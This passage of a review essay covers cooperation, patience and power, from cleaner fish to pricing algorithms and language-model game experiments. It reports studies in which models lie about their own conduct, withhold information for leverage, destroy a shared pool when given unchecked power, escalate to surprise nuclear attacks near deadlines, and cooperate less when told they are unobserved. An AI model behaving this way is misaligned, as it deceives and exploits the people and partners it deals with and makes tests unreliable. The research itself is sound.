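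Cleaner fish can cooperate without planning far ahead, because the same client may soon return. *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish* reports that a cleaner inspects an average of 2,297 clients a day and eats 1,218 parasites. Some clients are cleaned up to 144 times a day, or once every five minutes over twelve hours of daylight. Even a cleaner that cared only about the next quarter of an hour could lose something by cheating such a client.

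Cleaner fish often work in pairs, which creates a dilemma because whichever cheats first gets the client's mucus, and the client then leaves both. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that the larger male may chase a female that cheats, and that females cheat less when working with a male than when working alone. The client gets better service without doing the punishing itself.

But a longer shared future does not always improve behaviour. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* describes experiments at Lizard Island in Australia with 12 established pairs caught in each of two years. Researchers trained the fish to feed from plastic plates that followed the same rules as real clients, and compared how they behaved with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Females cooperated more with unfamiliar males. One hypothesis in the paper is that a male has less reason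 to punish his long-term partner because he partly depends on her success.

Other animals also treat partners differently depending on what they can get elsewhere. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* cites an experiment in which vervet monkeys groomed a group member more when it was the only one that could provide high-quality food. When a second monkey could provide it too, the first received less grooming. Its value as a partner fell because it could be replaced, as happened to the mill workers when the owner bought machines.

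### Few cases and unmeasured horizons

The historical cases are few, and scholars chose them knowing how they had turned out. Ikenberry compares four postwar settlements, which differ in many ways besides the winner's power and foresight. Anderson and McChesney were explaining a rise in violence that historians already knew about. Ashworth's evidence is broader, covering almost every British division, but it all comes from one war.

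None of these studies measured how much anyone cared about the future. A historian who treats a government's kept treaties as evidence of patience cannot then use that patience to explain why it kept them. Interest rates on government debt are an independent measure, but they also reflect lenders' fear of default. Even when leaders wrote about the distant future, as Washington did, their letters rarely show how much present gain they would have given up for it.

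Patience and power also tended to change together. As the United States grew stronger, it became more secure and could plan further ahead, so we cannot tell from its treatment of the tribes how a longer horizon would have changed that treatment if the balance of power had stayed the same.

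## Simulated populations and learning algorithms

In a simulation, a researcher can change the agents' patience without changing the balance of power, which historians cannot do. The agents are much less rational than the players in the folk theorems, who know the game and reason perfectly about it. In evolutionary models, each agent follows a fixed rule, and the rules that score higher become more common. In reinforcement learning, each agent starts out acting roughly at random and gradually learns to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Simulations help show whether agents that work by trial and error ever reach the outcomes that the theorems allow.

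### How patient a learner must be

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates of each action's value in each situation. After every round, it moves the relevant estimate towards the payoff it received plus δ times the best estimate for the situation it is now in. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to test the others. The programmer sets δ, so we know exactly how much weight the agent gives later rounds.

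Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived how high δ must be for cooperation to be stable among such learners. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit, b. Each learner remembers only the last round. Grim trigger can be stable if δ is greater than c/b, which equals the earlier threshold of g/(1 + g) because g = c/(b − c) in this game. Trial-and-error learners therefore need about as much patience as perfectly rational players, although they never reason about threats.

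A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after rounds in which they made different moves. A single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector gains 1 now and loses 4 in the next round, so cooperation is stable if δ is above 0.25, compared with 0.2 for grim trigger. The general condition is δ > c/(b − c). If b is no more than twice c, no amount of patience makes cooperation stable, because the defector loses no more in the round of punishment than it gained by defecting.

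When Geng and colleagues started their learners as constant defectors with δ = 0.999, the learners switched to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger is more fragile because agents that sometimes experiment will eventually defect by accident, and grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting forever. The main simulations of repeated play all used this high δ, so the evidence for the exact threshold comes from mathematical analysis.

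Constant defection was also stable, and the learners escaped it partly by luck. They updated their estimates from batches of recent rounds, and small batches made the estimates noisier. Geng and colleagues tested the effect in a one-shot game where the best reply is to match the other player's move. Learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with small batches. Large batches kept them defecting, because more accurate estimates of which move was best at the time made it harder to find a better outcome.

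Geng and colleagues also studied reputation. Suppose others see an agent's last move with probability q and refuse to help an agent they have seen defect. Defecting saves c now and loses b in the next round with probability q, so cooperation is stable if δq > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is stable only for δ above 0.22 if others see nine moves in ten, and is unstable even at δ = 1 if they see only one in ten.

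Learners may also cooperate by mistake. In a one-shot game with b = 2 and c = 1, a player always scores higher by defecting. But two learners that start with optimistic estimates and act at random less than 29% of the time can end up cooperating more than half the time, because they have not explored enough to correct their estimates. A simulation that ends in cooperation therefore does not prove that cooperation served the agents' interests.

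### Looking more moves ahead

Q-learners can be very patient without planning. To study planning separately, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that predict how their partner will respond (*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*). Each agent scores every possible sequence of its own moves over the next one, two or three rounds and favours sequences with better scores. It makes the first move of the sequence it chooses, then plans again. The agents play with Axelrod's payoffs and give some weight to their partner's payoff as well as their own.

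Against tit for tat, agents that looked one round ahead cooperated 47% of the time, and agents that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 95% of the time. The payoffs explain most of this difference, even if the agents have no concern for their partner. When the partner is about to cooperate, an agent looking one round ahead expects 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. An agent looking two rounds ahead expects 5 + 1 = 6 for defecting twice and 3 + 5 = 8 for cooperating now and defecting next time, so it cooperates. Because it plans again each round and reaches the same conclusion, it keeps putting off the defection.

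Deeper planning instead reduced cooperation when the partner was a similar agent that looked only one round ahead. When both agents put 30% of the weight on the other's payoff, mutual cooperation fell from 19.5% of rounds to 14.1% as one agent's planning depth rose from one round to three. At a weight of 40%, it fell from 53% to 46%, and at 50% or more it hardly changed. These partners barely responded to what the planner had just done, so the planner gained little in later rounds by cooperating.

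Albarracin and colleagues also tested planning depths of one to four rounds with a simpler model of the partner. Planning further ahead reduced cooperation wherever agents that looked one round ahead had cooperated often, in one case from 78% to 56%. Cooperation rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, in a game with a weaker temptation to defect, where agents that looked one round ahead had rarely cooperated. Deeper planning made the agents more sensitive to the consequences they predicted, which sometimes favoured cooperation and sometimes defection.

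Concern for the partner had a larger effect. Agents began cooperating in about half of rounds when they put 40% of the weight on the other's payoff. This means they valued it two thirds as much as their own, which is also the level of concern that makes cooperation worthwhile in a single round of Axelrod's game. Agents without this concern never cooperated with each other, even with a better method of predicting the other's moves. But this comparison used agents that looked only one round ahead, so it does not show that selfish agents with more foresight would also defect.

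Concern for their partners also made agents easy to exploit. One that put 60% of the weight on its partner's payoff kept cooperating with a constant defector, earning 0 a round while the defector earned 5. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, but this weight was fixed, so it did not stop cooperating.

### Removing a rival for a while

Earlier, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind had trained neural networks with a form of Q-learning in two small video games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a set time. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey, and both are rewarded if they are close enough when one of them catches it.

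In Gathering, agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more often when a joint capture earned a larger reward or when they could share the reward from further apart.

Firing the beam earns nothing by itself, so it resembles the takeover that gives up reward now for more later. Suppose an agent normally collects one apple every ten steps, must give up ten steps of collecting to hit its rival twice, and then collects twice as fast for 25 steps. With δ = 0.9 per step, the lost apples count for more than the extra ones, so the agent does better to leave its rival alone. With δ = 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the extra apples count for about twice as much as the lost ones. A more patient agent therefore has more reason to attack.

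Leibo and colleagues trained agents in two games and tabulated the payoffs of the cooperative and uncooperative behaviour the agents learned. By these payoffs, both games were prisoner's dilemmas, yet some changes to the set-up encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. The payoff table omits how agents carry out each kind of behaviour, which can affect what they learn.

### When one side has less to gain

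A strong agent may also stop cooperating because its partner has little to offer. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) defines power as how large a benefit an agent can give its partner. When both cooperate, the stronger agent gives (1 + α)b and the weaker gives (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality, so the total benefit is 2b whatever the value of α. Cooperating has the same cost, c, for both. Agents either play tit for tat or always defect, and successful strategies spread.

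Cooperation between unequal agents is stable if the chance of another round, δ, is greater than c/[(1 − α)b]. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, this gives:

| α | Stronger agent's payoff from cooperation | Weaker agent's payoff from cooperation | δ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | No δ is enough |

The stronger agent is the first to lose its reason to cooperate, because it gives a lot and receives little. This result depends on the model's assumption that the weaker agent cannot offer more. At α = 0.5, if the weaker agent could give an extra 0.3 each round, both agents would have reason to cooperate at any δ above 0.5, and the weaker agent would still keep 0.8.

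Colnaghi and colleagues let agents be strong in some encounters and weak in others, and allowed strategies that depend on which side is stronger. In the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies rarely spread. Agents ended up defecting against everyone when another round was unlikely, and playing tit for tat with everyone when it was likely.

The results were different in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind snow and either can clear it alone or share the work. At low to intermediate δ, the most successful strategy was to play tit for tat with equals and stronger agents and defect against weaker ones. At α = 0.5, if clearing the snow alone reduces a driver's payoff by 0.8, the weaker driver still gains 0.7 by doing so in the first round, while the stronger gets 0.5 without working. The weaker driver then stops helping, and the stronger loses the 0.1 a round it could have earned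 from sharing the work. When δ is high enough, that loss matters more, and tit for tat with everyone spreads instead. But in both games, cooperation became less common as inequality grew.

### Choosing whom to deal with

The political scientist Stephen Majeski reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004) by giving power to cooperative agents. He placed 10 cooperative states and 50 that always defected on a grid, where each interacted only with its immediate neighbours. States that did well produced copies of themselves, and those that ran out of resources disappeared.

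Majeski gave the cooperators one of two kinds of power. Some earned more than other states from every outcome. Others could refuse to deal with a neighbour that had defected in three of their last six encounters, but only if they were richer than that neighbour.

Without power, states that always cooperated never took over from the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. They did so in two of ten runs with higher payoffs and in seven with the ability to refuse. In five of those seven, however, cooperation later collapsed at least once. Refusing worked better because it let cooperators avoid long series of losses without punishing anyone. The defectors then interacted mostly with each other, and their mutual defection eventually drove them to extinction.

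In *Do Exploitive Agents Benefit from Asymmetric Power in International Politics?*, Majeski (2005) tested whether power would help exploiters in the same way. It helped them only in very restricted circumstances, which Majeski considers unlikely in international relations. The earlier simulations suggest this is because exploiters do well only while they have cooperators to exploit, and being able to avoid other states does not give them new ones.

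These results apply to a kind of power where even a powerful exploiter needs partners. The simulated states could not conquer a neighbour and keep its resources, and a state that dealt with nobody earned nothing.

### Cooperation at customers' expense

When two strong agents cooperate, the people they deal with may be worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for two competing firms. The programs had access to the previous round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. They learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the programs valued profit in the next round at 95% of profit in the current one (δ = 0.95), the firms' profits exceeded the competitive level by 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

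Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market and found similarly high prices. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and their programs charged about 1.78. At the higher price, the two firms' combined profit rises from about 0.45 to 0.64, but the benefit to customers, calculated with the standard formula for this kind of market, falls by more, from about 0.71 to 0.44.

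In this market, customers do worse when firms are more patient. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the firms' extra profit fell from 85% to 16% of the gap. (It rose slightly at even lower values, which they attribute to δ's effect on how quickly the programs learn.) The extra profit was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Firms also colluded when their costs were unequal. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the extra profit was still 71%, and the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of it. Even that firm could still undercut its rival, while the customers' only option was to buy less.

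Calvano and colleagues argued that prices stayed high because each program would punish the other for cutting its price. When they forced one program to lower its price for a round, the other lowered its price too, and both gradually returned to the old prices. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern, but they doubt that it is punishment. After training, they stopped the programs from learning and forced some of them to raise their prices. The rivals responded much as they did to a price cut. In nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so a return after a price cut is not evidence of a threat. They also calculated the best plan against each trained rival and found that a program could earn 17.5% more on average by switching to it. The programs kept prices high because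 they had never tried these more profitable plans.

The cooperation also depended on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the average price premium fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had found that rematched programs could partly restore high prices if they kept learning, but this took tens of thousands of rounds.

Some programs may still learn to collude in a way that would survive attempts to exploit it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, with each program playing a best reply to the other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler programs can raise prices without any threats. Customers pay more in either case, but a regulator would need different remedies.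 Separating two programs does little if each would charge high prices with any partner.

Some evidence of higher prices comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. In local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

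## Experiments with language models

The pricing programs had to learn their game by trial and error. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can play a game it has only just read about. The researcher describes the rules, the payoffs and the horizon in a prompt, and the model replies with a move. Many of these studies compare chat models, which answer straight away, with reasoning models, which first write out their working. Doing so usually makes them better at mathematics and planning.

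### Stating the discount factor

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to δ as the folk theorems suggest they should. In each round of their donation game, a program pairs agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give up 1 so that the other gets 5. Partners never meet again, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Recipients therefore cannot repay or punish a donor directly, but they post a public message about how the donor behaved, which later donors can read.

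With this cost and benefit, the threshold is the same as for grim trigger in Geng and colleagues' game: if nobody gives to an agent known to have refused, giving pays when δ is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues told each model to maximise its own long-term payoff, and ran the game at δ = 0.1, where giving does not pay, and at 0.5 and 0.99, where it does. Donors gave this often:

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
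|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 (reasoning) | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Average, chat | 50% | 63% | 87% |
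| Average, reasoning | 14% | 70% | 85% |

When the future was long, reasoning models and chat models gave about equally often. At δ = 0.1, most reasoning models stopped giving, while the chat models still gave half the time. The fairest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which can run with or without written reasoning. It gave less with reasoning than without at δ = 0.1, and slightly more at δ = 0.99. These figures are averages of only five runs, which differed widely for some models, such as Qwen3.

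Patience had this effect only because others learned of refusals. When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages but kept δ at 0.99, no reasoning model gave anything. In a simulated market where sellers could save money by making worse goods, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning chose high quality 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% with them.

Some models also misjudged the value of a long future. In another version, where donors could post reports about their own behaviour, Qwen3 refused to give every time, even at δ = 0.99, and reported its behaviour truthfully in only 36% of rounds. In one example, it reasoned that it should refuse and lie in the first round because nobody had a history yet, so no punishment was credible. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning had the same stated patience but correctly worked out what refusing would lead to, and it always gave and always told the truth.

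A model that can look ahead may still not do so. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30 rounds of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma against generous programs and extortionate ones, which are designed to exploit a cooperative partner. They found that reasoning models calculated payoffs one round at a time: if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how the other player will respond in the next.

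Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They measured how much more often a model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, this difference rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. It now kept cooperating with generous partners and still quickly stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. A similar reminder made little difference to the chat model they tested.

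The reminder did not change the payoffs or tell Qwen3-8B to give later rounds more weight, so it seems to have affected how far ahead the model looked. But the model may also have taken the reminder as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

### Known endings

Reasoning models also cooperate far less when they know which round is the last. Zhu and colleagues had models play a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and public messages. When the game had no known end and δ was 0.99, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning cooperated in every round and o4-mini cooperated in 95% of them. When the game had ten rounds, the rates were 1% and 5%. Embrey and colleagues' students needed many games to learn to defect a round or two sooner, whereas these models almost immediately reached the conclusion of backward induction, which is to defect from the first round. GPT-4o mini, a weaker chat model, still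 cooperated 84% of the time in the ten-round game, so better reasoning here led models to give up cooperation that would have benefited everyone.

Deadlines may matter in less abstract settings too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, nine without a deadline and twelve with one. In each turn, both models announced an intention and separately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one.

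In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced when there was no deadline, and it avoided escalating, often on moral grounds. Its opponents learned how far they could push it. When a deadline approached and it was losing, it sometimes launched a surprise nuclear attack. In the open-ended games, Claude built trust by doing what it said it would while the stakes were low, but it repeatedly went further than it had announced once the conflict grew more serious. An agent that planned to stop cooperating at the best moment would also behave well until then.

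No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any of the 21 games, though models sometimes reduced the violence. After one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The evidence about deadlines is weak because there were few games, and the crises with deadlines also differed in what was at stake. The games also do not isolate the effect of being stronger, because one side had better technology and the other had larger conventional forces. They do suggest that a model's restraint in a crisis with no deadline is a poor guide to how it will behave when it expects to lose by a certain date.

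### When helping costs nothing

In a prisoner's dilemma, a clever agent may defect because it correctly sees that defecting leaves it better off. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that reason to defect. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, but the prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

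A simple program that asked for everything it needed, shared everything others asked for and handed in its work promptly completed 204 tasks. Most models did far worse, and Yadav and colleagues wanted to know whether they could not do the job or would not help. In one test, a program made all the requests, so the models had little to do except decide whether to share. In the other, a program fulfilled every request, so the models only had to ask and hand in their work. The results are percentages of what the simple program achieved:

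| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests (tests willingness) | Automatic sharing (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but did the tasks poorly. OpenAI's o3 did the tasks very well when others' information arrived automatically, but completed few of them when success depended on sharing.

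The paper's title refers to cases such as o3, which did much worse in the ordinary game than the weaker o3-mini. But when only sharing mattered, the two models did about equally badly, at 15% and 17%. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and results in the ordinary game, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model may fail to cooperate, but not that capability makes models less cooperative.

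In the test of willingness, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5 mini's from 39% to 19%, even though automatic requests should have made the game easier. In the ordinary game, o3-mini had answered 95% of the requests it received. Perhaps some models share more readily when they also have something to ask for, or handle large numbers of requests badly.

The models' private notes support the view that o3 was deliberately withholding information. It explicitly mentioned withholding or gaining leverage in 39% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This resembles the conditional cooperation that works well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model seems to have bargained out of habit, even though everyone in this game would have done better by sharing freely.

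When Yadav and colleagues paid senders a bonus for each piece they shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks, about half of the maximum. Explicit instructions, including one to send whatever other agents asked for, raised o3's output by 83%. The same instructions doubled GPT-5 mini's output, a larger gain than it got from the bonus.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which language models played public-good games. Helping the group meant giving up some of their own payoff, and players could pay to punish each other. Reasoning models contributed less than other models and tended to avoid groups that used punishment, so both they and their groups ended up with less.

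Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that reasoning makes models less cooperative, because their reasoning models cooperated whenever reputation made it worthwhile. Both results can hold if reasoning models are better at noticing when free riding benefits them. But this does not explain why o3 withheld information when it had nothing to gain. Models sometimes fail to cooperate because they follow incentives too closely, and sometimes because they treat an ordinary joint task as a contest.

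### Stronger negotiators

In these experiments, each model mostly played with copies of itself. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead paired models of different capability, using over 30 models in more than 5,000 games. The models divided up items, bargained over a treaty or decided which public projects to fund. More capable models increased the players' total value, but also took more from weaker partners.

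A weaker partner can lose even when the total grows. Suppose two weak models would produce 10 and get 5 each. If a stronger model replaces one of them, raises the total to 12 and takes 7.5, the remaining weak model gets only 4.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent can therefore leave someone worse off. They also found that the change from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of the leading models they tested.

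Judging whether a stronger model takes too much requires a standard of fairness. For the first two games, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the same experiments, used the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. If they have 10 to divide and would otherwise get nothing, an equal split gives a product of 25, while a split of 7 and 3 gives 21. The standard already accounts for how well each side would do without a deal, so a model that gets more than its Nash share has done so by bargaining better, not by having a better alternative to a deal.

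The thesis and the conference paper differ about treaties. In the thesis, signs of exploitation are strongest in the division of items and in diplomatic agreements, while Zhang and colleagues report that differences in capability did less harm to treaty bargaining than to the other two games. They also found that letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve their bargaining results, so a stronger model's advantage doesn't seem to come just from that.

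A weaker agent may make little difference in everyday purchases. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail price negotiations than when both sides' agents were equally capable. An agent's mistakes could be much more expensive. One agent told to spend $500 on an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

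*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models created more value, but that the division of that value depended heavily on which companies had made the two models. When a model faced one from another company, its typical style could affect its share more than its capability did.

The models in that study reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, but took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark. Because value shrank with every round, they lost 21% to 34% of the best possible total, depending on how patient the two sides were. When the researchers removed the discounting instructions from the prompt, bargaining lasted even longer. Fearon's model also predicts longer delays when waiting matters less, though his negotiators were holding out for a particular deal.

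Holding out did not always reduce the joint gains. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. A buyer and a seller each knew only their own price limit and had ten rounds to agree on a price. The model that got the largest share of the gains and the most deals opened with extreme offers and then made measured concessions. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

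The prompts recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so a model's success may partly reflect how well it followed good advice. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues that improving models' capabilities will not be enough to make them negotiate rationally and fairly.

None of this requires the stronger model to have more power. In an ordinary negotiation, the weaker side can refuse a bad deal, and it loses mainly by accepting one. In Lambrecht and colleagues' study, the more intelligent students insisted on their preferred outcome more often but didn't get it more often, perhaps because their partners could see what they were doing. A negotiator with a larger advantage in skill may be harder to resist.

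### Bosses and kings

Borah gave one model real control over the others' payoffs within the game. Four copies of a model share a pool worth 120 and take from it for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of 120, but if less than 12 is left, the pool is permanently gone. The group can therefore take 60 a round without reducing a full pool.

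In the basic version, all four agents choose at once and can each take up to 30. In the second version, one of them is a boss, who has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. The design comes from an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people.

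Even a selfish king should leave most of the pool alone. Suppose the three peasants take 15 each, which leaves 75. If the king also takes 15, its payoff is 5 + 15 = 20, and the pool recovers fully. If it takes all 75, its payoff is 25, but it gets nothing in any later round, so it gains 5 now and loses 20 in the next round alone. Over 12 rounds, the king's total payoff is about 240 if it takes 15 each time and 25 if it takes everything in the first round.

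This is close to the case Thompson describes. Nobody can punish the king, but it depends on something it can destroy, so foresight should keep it from harming the peasants until the last round.

For most models it did not. Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals. It was 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. These are the shares of runs in which the pool survived for six of the models:

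| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five runs, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5's pool survived every run when the last agent to choose had a limit and none when that agent had no limit. GPT-4o did better than several models with stronger reasoning. Its pool survived every run with a king, which only Gemini 3.1 Flash matched among the other five models.

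Most of the kings seem to have had the knowledge they needed. When Borah tested the six models separately on questions about the game, they chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain in 92% to 96% of questions about total payoffs over several rounds. GPT-4o mini also identified a sustainable amount to take every time, yet as king it destroyed the pool in the first round. This resembles the "goal neglect" that Proto and colleagues saw in some students.

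Selfishness alone cannot explain the collapses, because a selfish king with foresight would have preserved the pool. It may help explain the runs that survived. In examples from GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, as a patient selfish agent would. Agents with equal power may also have behaved this way. Llama's total payoff was 920 in every run of the basic game, exactly what the group would get by taking 60 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth.

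The results cover only one kind of power. Borah's king could take everything once but could not live without the pool, so its w was 0. A king with another source of income would have had less reason for restraint.

### Prompts, habits and missing stakes

A person who plays for money has something to lose, but a model's payoffs and discount factor are only words in its prompt. In Dal Bó's experiment, a die roll could end the game, whereas Zhu and colleagues stopped each run after a set number of rounds, whatever the stated δ. Their results therefore show that some models can work out what an agent with a given δ should do, and will play that part when told to. They are much weaker evidence of how much weight a model gives the future when the prompt doesn't state δ.

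Details of the prompt that should be irrelevant can also affect the results. Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves g, ℓ and all the thresholds unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* links models' strategies in the repeated game to the size of the payoffs. It also examines the language of the prompt.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects on models from different families. A study that gives such an instruction to one model may therefore get the opposite result from a study of another model.

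Each model was still fairly consistent in its own behaviour. After seeing a model's choices in five to ten scenarios, Za and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in others. They also found that a model cooperated with a copy of itself because it expected their choices to be correlated, not because it recognised itself. It cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were similarly correlated with its own. This fits the argument that agents who reason alike have grounds to cooperate in a single round.

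Models may also be repeating textbook answers. The reasoning in Zhu and colleagues' examples uses textbook terms, and the prompts contained some game theory, though the two most cooperative reasoning models did about as well without it. In one test, agents could send only a 0 or a 1 about each other, with no agreed meaning, and cooperation dropped sharply. In an example from this test, o4-mini refused to give, reasoning that others would not return the favour if nobody could interpret the signals. A model that only recited "cooperate when the future is long" would probably have missed this.

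Imitation is harder to rule out when a prompt gives the model a role. Borah defined power by the order of moves and by how much each agent could take, and did not tell any agent to be greedy. But the prompts used the words "king" and "peasant", and models are trained on many stories about greedy kings. Payne's models were likewise playing leaders in a nuclear crisis, which people have written about mostly because it might go terribly wrong.

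Training to be helpful and harmless could have the opposite effect. GPT-4o mini gave to every recipient at δ = 0.1, even though it was told to pursue its own payoff and giving reduced that payoff. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but people tended to insist on fairness, while the models made concessions and proposed deals that others were likely to accept. Bergemann and colleagues blame some bad deals on training that rewards models for being agreeable.

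An agreeable model may cooperate without being threatened, which is what people would need from an agent they could not punish. But a habit of agreeing with everyone makes a model easy to exploit, and the habit may not hold under pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended crises but escalated drastically when a deadline approached.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it thinks somebody is watching. In single-round games, Jung and colleagues told models either that their move would go on a public record or that it was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the move was public, compared with 4 points for chat models. When the move was anonymous, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best reputation than against those with a slightly lower one, perhaps because the partners with the best reputation were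 the safest to exploit.

But a researcher reads the "anonymous" moves too, and a capable model could infer this. If that made it behave better, experiments like these would overstate how well it treats partners in private. It could also behave worse in a test because nobody would really be hurt. Most of the models named here date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may be better at telling a test from a real negotiation.

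## What follows for advanced AI

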